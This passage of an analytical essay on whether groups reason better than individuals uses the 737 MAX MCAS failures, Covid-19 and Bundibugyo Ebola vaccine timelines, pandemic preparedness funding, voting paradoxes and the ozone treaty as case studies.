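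Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, by name and as a new system, and that it had disclosed the expansion to low speeds. FAA staff had also seen the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but concluded that it had played down the system's importance. The committee could not tell whether leaving MCAS out of the manuals and withholding the test data were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

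A meeting on 22 June 2016 helps to separate the two explanations. A week earlier, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser, an engineer had asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack sensor failed. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down at once. At the meeting, the group recognised that a false high reading could set off MCAS. They had now connected two of the main facts, but they decided that MCAS needed no redesign for this failure.

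Part of their reasoning was that other systems would also react to the failure, for example by shaking the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all these alarms at once. In the accidents, the alarms added to the pilots' workload and did not immediately lead them to the right procedure. Better communication within Boeing would not have told the group how pilots would cope, because nobody there had collected that information.

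Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what happened after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA soon knew that a false reading could set off MCAS repeatedly and that a crew had failed to stop it. Yet the MAX kept flying for more than four months, and in January 2019 Boeing was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the pilots' training manuals. People at both organisations may have believed that new instructions to pilots were enough.

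Incentives probably caused much of the ignorance. If Boeing had presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA would probably have examined it in a separate paper, as it did for 88 other issues on the MAX. The international panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. Boeing's description of MCAS made that review less likely, and so kept apart facts that a regulator might have combined.

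### Would one excellent chief engineer have caught it?

The MAX already had a chief engineer, but he approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, could act repeatedly and might be too fast for some pilots. These were three of the most important facts about MCAS, and they take only a sentence to state. Someone who learned them could have understood the danger without a lifetime of study, which reading the whole classification of finite simple groups might require.

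An engineer serving as an authorised representative came close to catching the flaw, asking in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS and raising the problem of repeated activation in June 2016. This suggests that an able engineer with Teal's authority could have caught it, and the tanker offered a ready solution. That engineer would not have needed to know how quickly pilots react, since a second sensor would have let the software detect a disagreement between the two and switch MCAS off.

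But the chief would have had to know where to look. The 777 programme released about 90,000 digital datasets. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person more than seven working years, so a chief engineer has to rely on others to pick out what matters. In May 2013 Teal did send colleagues a list of 14 major open issues that included MCAS. The concern he recorded was that it might increase the training pilots needed.

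The committee partly blames the way the engineers were organised. None reported directly to Teal, who said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 777's teams also borrowed their members from separate engineering departments. A clearer difference is that the 777's engineers examined how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, whereas a US government review found that nobody had required or presented a comparable assessment of the MAX's overall safety risk.

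A more skilled engineer in Teal's job would still have faced conflicting goals and the same pressure to leave the design alone. Teal was responsible for meeting both the training target and the safety requirements, and Boeing gave him shares after the MAX's first flight, partly for keeping the programme on schedule.

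## Thinking speed: the Covid-19 vaccines

Dividing the design of the 777 among thousands of engineers saved an enormous amount of time, but that doesn't mean many people can settle a single question faster than one person can. Ten doctors can see ten times as many patients in a day as one doctor, but a patient who consults all ten won't get a diagnosis ten times faster.

Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given time, such as the number of patients the doctors see in a day. Delay is the time between asking a question and getting the answer, such as a patient's wait for a diagnosis. Collectives easily beat individuals on throughput. The race for a Covid-19 vaccine shows how far they can also cut delay, because everyone involved had strong reasons to hurry and the US government alone had committed about $13 billion to it by the end of 2020.

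### From genome to vaccine in 343 days

Moderna, a US biotechnology company, developed its vaccine with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government research institute. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccinated person's cells use the instructions to make the "spike" protein found on the surface of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise the protein.

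Vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 usually involves up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in a much larger group. The table counts days from 10 January 2020, when researchers put the virus's genome online, though Moderna dates this to 11 January.

| Day | Date in 2020 | Step | What ran alongside it or held it up |
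|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 January | Genome goes online | – |
| 3 | 13 January | Moderna and NIAID settle the design | Needed the genome |
| 28 | 7 February | Moderna finishes the first trial batch | Production time |
| 45 | 24 February | Moderna ships the batch | Quality tests |
| 66 | 16 March | Phase 1 begins | Some animal studies could run alongside |
| 112 | 1 May | Moderna announces a deal for mass production | In parallel with phase 1 |
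| 140 | 29 May | Phase 2 begins | In parallel with phase 1 |
| 199 | 27 July | Phase 3 begins | Waited for immune responses in phase 1, which was still running |
| 286 | 22 October | Phase 3 has its 30,000 volunteers | Recruitment |
| 316 | 21 November | 196 volunteers have caught Covid-19 | Waited for infections |
| 325 | 30 November | Moderna requests authorisation | Waited for safety follow-up |
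| 343 | 18 December | US regulator authorises the vaccine | Review and a committee meeting |

The design took three days, less than 1 per cent of the total time. Even if the designers had thought infinitely fast, people would have had the vaccine at most three days sooner. People also had to think about how to run the trials and interpret the results, but about four-fifths of the time passed after the first volunteer's injection, and much of that was waiting.

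### Starting the next step early

A vaccine company normally finishes one step, studies the results and only then pays for the next. This is slow, but it avoids spending heavily to mass-produce a vaccine that turns out not to work. In 2020 governments took on much of that financial risk. The US government awarded Moderna up to $483 million in April. On 1 May, when nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked, the company announced a deal with the manufacturer Lonza to make up to a billion doses a year, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020).

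The trials overlapped too. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* describes how phase 2 began with 600 volunteers while phase 1 was still running. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US government's vaccine programme, written for Congress, found that every company in phase 3 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, a step it said would normally have taken six months.

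At least half of the companies also began phase 1 before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies at the same time as the human trials or relied on earlier results from vaccines that used the same technology. These shortcuts had drawbacks. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

The programme backed six vaccines that used three technologies. If each had a 50 per cent chance of success and took a year to test, testing them one after another until one worked would take two years on average. Testing all six at once would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success within a year (1 − 0.5^6) if the outcomes were independent. In practice the chance would be somewhat lower, because vaccines that share a technology can fail for the same reason. Parallel attempts can therefore shorten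 the wait for a first success even when no single attempt gets faster.

### What extra staff could not hurry

Volunteers in phase 1 received two doses 28 days apart. After the first dose, fewer than half had detectable antibodies that could block the virus in a laboratory test. After the second dose, all the volunteers did. The researchers would have learned much less if they had stopped after one dose, and hiring more researchers would not have made anyone's immune system respond sooner. A slide from Moderna (2020) lists the results the company needed before starting phase 3, including safety and immune responses after the second dose.

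Phase 3 began on 27 July, according to NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020). Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and researchers had to wait for people to fall ill before they could compare the groups. Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020) reports 196 cases by 21 November, 11 among 14,134 vaccinated people and 185 among 14,073 people on placebo. The vaccinated group's risk was therefore about 5.9 per cent of the placebo group's, which makes the vaccine 94.1 per cent effective.

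More volunteers, unlike more staff, could have shortened this wait. With twice as many volunteers at the same risk, 196 cases would have appeared in roughly half the time. More volunteers would not have shortened the safety follow-up, because watching 60,000 people for two months takes as long as watching 30,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted half the volunteers to be followed for at least two months after their second dose. According to Moderna's *mRNA-1273 Briefing Document Addendum*, its data of 11 November had a median follow-up of seven weeks. By the time it authorised the vaccine, the FDA had data with a median of more than two months.

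These waits give a rough minimum for the whole project. Phase 1 required 28 days between doses and about two weeks for the second dose to take effect, for a total of about 42 days. Phase 3 required another 28 days between doses and about 60 days of follow-up, for a total of about 88. Even if every other step had been instantaneous, the same trials would have taken about 130 days, more than a third of the actual 343.

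### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit. It comes from an argument that the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time, and a share f of it can be split equally among n workers. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the shared part takes f/n. The job therefore speeds up by a factor of:

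speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If f = 0.9, ten workers finish 1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast as one. The remaining tenth of the work still takes a tenth of the original time however many workers join, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

| Share that can be split (f) | 10 workers | 100 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

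Faster work could have sped up the vaccine's development by a factor of at most 343/130, or about 2.6, because the 130 days of waiting would have remained. The same limit would apply to AI agents, however fast they worked, if the trials stayed the same.

In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that Amdahl's argument was too pessimistic, because people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems instead of running the old one faster. Suppose ten workers spend one hour on a part that only one person can work on at a time and nine hours on a part they share. One worker would need 1 + 90 = 91 hours, so the ten are 9.1 times as fast. A hundred workers could do ten times as much shared work in the same ten hours, which would make them about 90 times as fast as one person.

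Gustafson's calculation is correct, but it describes throughput. The hundred workers get far more done, but the result still takes ten hours. A vaccine programme with ten times the staff could test more vaccines on more people without getting its first answer ten times sooner.

A bigger difficulty in applying the law to people is that f can change. Companies normally wait until after the trials to begin mass production because of the financial risk, but they can start early if somebody else will cover the loss should the vaccine fail. Starting early turned a serial step into a parallel one. The wait for an immune response is much harder to reorganise in this way.

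The law also assumes that one worker could do the whole job, given enough time. That makes sense for identical processors, but no single person could have run a trial with 30,000 volunteers or learned every trade needed to make the vaccine. Only a group can do such jobs, so there is no solo time to compare with the group's.

### Brooks's law

In Amdahl's formula, adding workers never slows a job, because the formula has no term for the difficulty of coordinating them. The computer scientist Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding workers often does slow software projects. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

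One reason is that new people need training. Suppose a team of five has four weeks of work left, and its manager hires five more people. For four weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and teaching them takes up half of the original members' time. The remaining work would then take the original five another two weeks, so ten people can finish it in one. The project takes five weeks instead of four. If the team had begun with eight weeks of work left, the same hires would have cut the time from eight weeks to seven.

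The other reason is communication. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours with each colleague. Ten people then have 310 hours in total left for the work itself, and twenty have 420. But thirty have only 330, and forty have 40, the same as one person working alone.

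Brooks admitted that the law was an outrageous oversimplification. It fails when there is enough time to train newcomers, as in the eight-week example, or when people don't all need to talk to one another. The 777's design teams, for example, agreed on interfaces so that most of their engineers didn't have to. The programmer Eric Raymond later argued that thousands of volunteers can look for bugs in open-source software because each one needs to talk only to whoever coordinates the project.

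Vaccine production had a similar advantage. Factories can fill vials at the same time with little coordination, so adding factories raises output. There were still bottlenecks. GAO reports that one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. By the end of January 2021, Moderna and Pfizer, the first two companies with authorised vaccines, had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they were due to supply by the end of March.

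### Reaching one conclusion

When a question cannot be split into parts, a group cannot have the answer before its quickest member does. Persuading the other members then takes more time. A larger group is more likely to include someone very quick, but it also has more people to persuade.

Once the results were in, it was easy to tell whether Moderna's vaccine prevented Covid-19. If the vaccine had done nothing, each of the 196 cases would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of finding 11 or fewer in the vaccinated group would have been less than 1 in 10^40. One statistician could have worked this out in a few minutes.

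The collective decision took longer. Moderna asked for authorisation on 30 November, and the FDA's outside advisers met on 17 December. They voted 20 to 0 in favour, with one abstention, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*). Because the vote was so one-sided, almost any adviser could have given the same answer alone.

But the FDA also had to decide whether the vaccine was safe and whether the factories could make it reliably. A mistake about either could have harmed millions of people, and a second group of experts might catch something the company had missed. A more thorough regulatory review of the 737 MAX would probably have exposed a fatal flaw. That kind of protection may have justified an 18-day review.

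Some delays served aims that a scientist working alone might have ignored. Moderna slowed recruitment in September to enrol more people from ethnic minorities, who eventually made up 37 per cent of the volunteers, according to a Washington Post story in KFF Health News' *Moderna Recruits 30,000 Volunteers To Max Out Final-Stage Vaccine Trial*. The slower recruitment gave better evidence about groups that earlier trials had often neglected.

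### The years before the sprint

The three-day design depended on years of earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing the chemistry of mRNA could stop it from provoking a strong inflammatory reaction. Scientists studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS later found that two small changes held its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and NIAID made the same kind of change to the new virus's spike.

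Moderna had also practised. It began a trial of an mRNA vaccine against a strain of bird flu in December 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Moderna*, and the Covid-19 vaccine was its tenth against an infectious disease to enter human trials. More than 1,400 people had already taken part in trials of the other nine. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the company's fastest previous vaccine, against Zika, took ten months to produce. Moderna and the government researchers had been planning a "dry run" to find out how quickly they could respond to a new virus, and they used the new coronavirus for it.

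Measured from Karikó and Weissman's discovery in 2005, the work took more than 15 years, and the 343 days of 2020 were about 6 per cent of it. The starting point is somewhat arbitrary, since the discovery had predecessors and much of the research served other vaccines. But the long preparation shows how a collective can use throughput to reduce a later delay. Many laboratories can study different viruses and techniques in parallel, without knowing which will matter, so less work remains when one suddenly does.

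### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 governments, companies and health organisations adopted the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of discovering a pandemic threat. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (IPPS, January 2026), from the secretariat that monitors the mission, reported that the target was not yet achievable in many areas.

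Moderna's trials needed at least 130 days, so a two-dose vaccine tested in the same way would miss the target however many people worked on it. Regulators could accept shorter follow-up or measure antibody levels instead of counting infections, but either would mean authorising vaccines on less direct evidence. Researchers could also complete early trials of vaccines against related viruses before an outbreak, if somebody paid for them.

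A real test began on 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus. No approved vaccine existed for this virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, issued its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford University vaccine.

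In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. But there was still no approved vaccine at day 100, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* by Lurie and Kelland (2026), two CEPI staff members. They warned that the later trials would face delays without another $128 million. CEPI was asking for that money, so it had reason to stress funding, but they also named slow approvals and weak disease surveillance as obstacles.

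The trial to test whether vaccines worked was still awaiting ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began later that month with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against a different Ebola virus. Oxford's vaccine joined on 30 November, CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports. That was 199 days after the Democratic Republic of Congo declared the outbreak, the same number of days Moderna took to get from the genome to phase 3 in 2020. By 30 November, the outbreak had killed 6,082 people, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

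The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses without waiting to learn whether the vaccine worked. The trial's method could also shorten the wait for infections. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that researchers offer vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, who run a much higher risk than the general population, so a smaller trial can produce an answer sooner. But health workers have to find the contacts first, and in August Lurie and Kelland judged contact tracing too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

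## Setting priorities: preparing for pandemics

CEPI wanted $128 million for its Ebola vaccine trials, while Covid-19 had cost governments about $10 trillion by March 2021. It is largely true that humanity has its priorities badly wrong on pandemics, but the shortfall is narrower than this comparison suggests.

### What pandemics cost and what governments spend

Covid-19 killed more than seven million people, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures cited in Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026). Some economists had estimated the cost of pandemic risk before Covid-19 arrived. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, noted in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start* that the SARS epidemic of 2003 cost the world economy $30 billion in four months. With Victoria Fan and Dean Jamison, he estimated the expected loss from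 influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, including the value of lives lost.

An expected loss is an average over good and bad years. A disaster that costs $10 trillion and has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year has an expected loss of $500 billion a year, although it costs nothing in most years.

*Closing the Deal* (2025) gives a more recent estimate of over $700 billion a year. The report is by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, a panel of experts advising the G20 group of large economies. The panel took the figure from Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023). Rachel Glennerster was also on the panel, so its report does not independently confirm the estimate.

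| Worldwide | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected losses from future pandemics | Over $700 billion a year |
| Spending on preparedness and response, 2016 | $113 billion |
| The same, 2021 | $267 billion |
| The same, 2022 | $230 billion |
| Panel's minimum for all such spending | $110–220 billion a year |
| Part of that minimum for shared international needs | $15 billion a year |

Expected losses are several times larger than spending, but that does not prove that governments spend too little. Another billion dollars of preparation would be a waste if it prevented less than a billion dollars of losses.

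Total spending before Covid-19 was also close to the bottom of the range the panel now recommends, though the panel doubts that $100 billion a year would be enough. Spending was very uneven. In 2022 rich countries spent about $122 per person and the poorest about $3.50, 78 per cent of which came from outside donors. The clearest shortfall is in the $15 billion a year for things that protect everyone, such as disease surveillance, vaccine research and spare factory capacity.

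### A cost-benefit calculation

The $15 billion target comes from *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the first report of the G20 High Level Independent Panel. The panel estimated that Covid-19 had cost governments $10 trillion, about 300 times the extra spending it proposed each year. That extra spending, which included countries' spending on their own health systems, therefore came to roughly $33 billion a year.

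If the next pandemic of that size came in 20 years, the extra spending until then would total about $670 billion, and the pandemic would cost 15 times as much. But most of the spending would come years before the pandemic, and economists give later costs less weight. In present-value terms, the panel found that the pandemic would cost 10 times as much as the preparations if it came in 20 years, and 25 times as much if it came in 10. A discount rate of about 4 per cent a year gives the same results.

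The panel assumed that preparation would halve the chance of a pandemic and halve the cost of any that still happened. That would leave a quarter of the expected cost (0.5 × 0.5), so governments would save three-quarters. On those assumptions, they would save 8 to 18 times what they spent.

The two halvings are illustrative guesses. The calculation also assumes that a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 is certain if nobody prepares. If the chance of such a pandemic in 20 years' time were only 50 per cent, the saving would fall from about 8 times the spending to about 4. If preparation also cut the expected cost by only 20 per cent instead of 75, governments would just break even (10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1).

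The $10 trillion figure is flawed too. It includes support payments and tax relief, which moved money to households and firms without destroying it, but leaves out deaths, lost schooling and most of the damage to private businesses. The omissions are probably larger than the payments and tax relief, so the case for spending more looks strong even if the panel was much too hopeful about what preparation can do.

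Glennerster and colleagues studied a narrower plan to build vaccine factories in advance. It would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, and provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. They estimated an expected gain of more than $500 billion after costs, compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing.

### What governments did next

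The 2021 panel proposed a new fund with $10 billion a year. Governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022 but gave it far less. By March 2026, 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion in total (Pandemic Fund, 2026), which is less than four months of funding at the rate the panel proposed. After a pledging event in Brazil in 2024, the fund had $982 million of the $2 billion it was seeking in its second funding drive, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

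The fund could put more money to use, since applicants have asked for more than six times what it had available. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026.

Other health budgets shrank. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion in 2025 and raised $11.34 billion at its main pledging event, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. The United States pledged $4.6 billion of that but dismantled much of its foreign aid system the same year. Meanwhile, NATO members agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5 per cent of GDP. The G20 High Level Independent Panel asks countries to spend 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of GDP on pandemics.

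The WHO's member states also negotiated a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but no country can sign it yet because an annex on sharing pathogens is unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

Developing countries want the two halves of that bargain to be equally firm. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. Some negotiators reply that companies may be able to get genetic sequences anyway. Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member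 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

This delay is at least partly a bargaining problem rather than simple neglect. A country that hands over samples without a firm promise in return gives up its main leverage, and may again wait months for vaccines while richer countries use them. Everyone at the talks could prefer some agreement to none and still hold out for a better one.

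### Why the money does not follow the risk

Part of the explanation is that a government pays for preparation now, from its own budget, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other countries. Preparedness is partly a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. The 2021 panel warned of a "waiting game" in which each government delays because it expects others to pay. Similarly, a country that reports an outbreak quickly helps everyone else but may lose tourists and trade. The 2025 panel therefore suggested compensating such countries.

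This cannot be the whole explanation, because Glennerster and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain more than $60 billion, after costs, from a vaccine programme it undertook alone. Such spending is also hard to secure because the politicians who raise the money will probably have left office before anyone benefits. Governments do pay for armies that they hope never to use, but an army has a ministry to argue for it and an enemy that voters can picture. In October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to count pandemic preparation as "biodefence", a part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies would benefit from such spending, but the argument may still work because defence budgets are growing.

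Attention also follows recent events. Spending on preparedness and response more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. Much of the increase paid for fighting Covid-19, so a fall afterwards was natural. But interest in the next pandemic fell as well, although the G20 High Level Independent Panel thinks the risk is rising. By September 2026 many world leaders seemed to have little interest in the subject, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*. Successful prevention reduces interest further, because voters don't see the outbreaks it prevents.

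Finally, nobody is responsible for comparing all global problems. A national finance ministry has to weigh hospitals against roads because both draw on one budget, but the world has no such budget or ministry. The 2021 panel said that planning for catastrophes other than pandemics and climate change was outside its scope. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly had declarations on pandemics, sea-level rise and racism on its agenda. A country could support all three without saying which should get money first.

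### Condorcet cycles

If governments tried to rank global problems by voting, they could run into a difficulty that Condorcet described alongside his jury theorem. Suppose three voters rank three priorities as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pandemics | Climate | Poverty |
| Ben | Climate | Poverty | Pandemics |
| Chloe | Poverty | Pandemics | Climate |

Ana and Chloe put pandemics above climate, so pandemics win that vote two to one. Ana and Ben put climate above poverty, so climate wins two to one. The group should therefore put pandemics above poverty. But Ben and Chloe put poverty above pandemics, so poverty wins two to one and the group's ranking is circular.

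Each voter has a sensible ranking, but the group as a whole has none, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the group first chooses between pandemics and climate, then compares the winner with poverty, poverty wins. If it starts with climate and poverty, pandemics win. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such problem. He considered two or more voters, at least three options, and five conditions that seem reasonable:

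- The rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.
- No single voter always gets their way, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails the consistency condition, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes show.

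Points systems always give a consistent ranking, but they can fail the condition about A, B and C. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank pandemics first, climate second and poverty third. Two others rank climate first, poverty second and pandemics third. Climate wins with 7 points to 6 for pandemics. If the two voters then move poverty to last place, pandemics become their second choice and win by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether pandemics matter more than climate.

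The theorem rules out a guarantee that collective rankings will be coherent, but most still can be. If three voters rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle only one time in 18. With a very large number of voters, it does so about 9 per cent of the time. Cycles become more likely with more options, but real opinions are not random, and people who broadly agree rarely produce cycles.

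Cycles also cannot occur when an odd number of voters choose a point on a single scale and each prefers options closer to their own ideal. Deciding how much to spend on preparedness is roughly that kind of choice, and the middle voter's preferred amount beats any other in a majority vote. Dividing a budget among pandemics, climate and poverty is harder, because the options don't lie on a single scale.

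So Arrow's theorem is a poor explanation for the neglect of pandemics, because governments have never held the votes that could produce a cyclic ranking of pandemics and other problems.

### Do individuals set priorities any better?

Individuals are often bad at this too. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People responded to the kind of problem but hardly to its size, which psychologists call scope neglect. In some other surveys, people do offer more for larger benefits, but the increase is often much smaller than the difference in scale.

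People also put off things they consider important. James Choi and colleagues found in 2002 that, of every 100 employees at one US company, 68 thought they were saving too little for retirement. Of these, 24 planned to save more within a few months, but only 3 did. Even one person's preferences can form Condorcet's circle. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them had circular preferences.

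The average person is therefore not a good model for governments. The best individuals set priorities better, mainly because they do the calculations. Summers and his co-authors had made a reasonable estimate of the losses from pandemics before Covid-19, and a single economist could check the 2021 panel's calculations in an afternoon.

But the collective had access to the same calculation. The G20 asked a small group of experts for advice in January 2021 and received it about five months later, so the first half of the delegation argument held. The failure came when governments had to act on the advice. An individual who decides to buy insurance can just pay for it, while the G20's experts had to persuade dozens of finance ministries.

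One powerful person would not necessarily have done better. A president who understood the figures could have built the American vaccine factories and left the country better off, but one who dismissed them could just as easily have cancelled the programme, with nobody to overrule the mistake.

### By whose standard?

Humanity has no single goal, so it may seem meaningless to say that it has the wrong priorities. Some people care most about poverty today, others about future generations, and others about their own country. A government that spends little on preparing for pandemics may care more about something else.

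We can test this without deciding whose values are right by comparing what governments do with what they say they want. On 12 October 2026, the General Assembly adopted its pandemic declaration with 153 of the UN's 193 members in favour, 3 against and 2 abstaining (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). A July draft of the text had governments say that the world was "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026). Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against the declaration. The US representative had objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its references to the unfinished annex, but these objections do not imply that pandemics are unimportant.

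This is fairly weak evidence of a shared goal, because the declaration is not binding and a government can vote for better preparation without giving up anything else. Like the employees who thought they should save more, governments may sincerely want better preparation, but not enough to pay for it.

Low spending does not prove indifference either. If each government waits for others to contribute, all can end up with less protection than they would have been willing to buy together. A better test would be a vote on a binding plan in which every country paid a fixed share. The 2021 panel proposed such contributions, but governments set up a fund that depends on voluntary pledges.

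The charge of misplaced priorities is strongest against rich countries, which could easily afford the $15 billion a year. It is much weaker against a poor country that spends $3.50 per person on preparedness. If its clinics lack malaria drugs today, buying those first may be the right decision, even for someone who takes pandemics very seriously.

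## Long-term plans: the ozone layer and the climate

The ozone layer will need most of a century to recover from damage that scientists first predicted in 1974, and few of the people who began efforts to repair it will live to see it recover. A plan of this length takes long-horizon agency, which means choosing a goal, keeping to it, noticing failure and correcting course. AI researchers use similar language about tasks that last hours or days, but the plans for the ozone layer and the climate last for generations.

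### Ozone: from a warning to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of this layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is left unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

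The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but there was no worldwide limit for another nine years. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a loss that large. An American satellite had recorded it too, but software had flagged the readings as possible errors.

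Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every country eventually joined.

By 2025 the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's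 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that administers the treaty, attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to unusually strong winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica. To separate the treaty's effect from the weather, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the pattern of recovery that falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals should produce, and found it.

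### Correcting course

The treaty's members have also dealt with problems nobody foresaw in 1987. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

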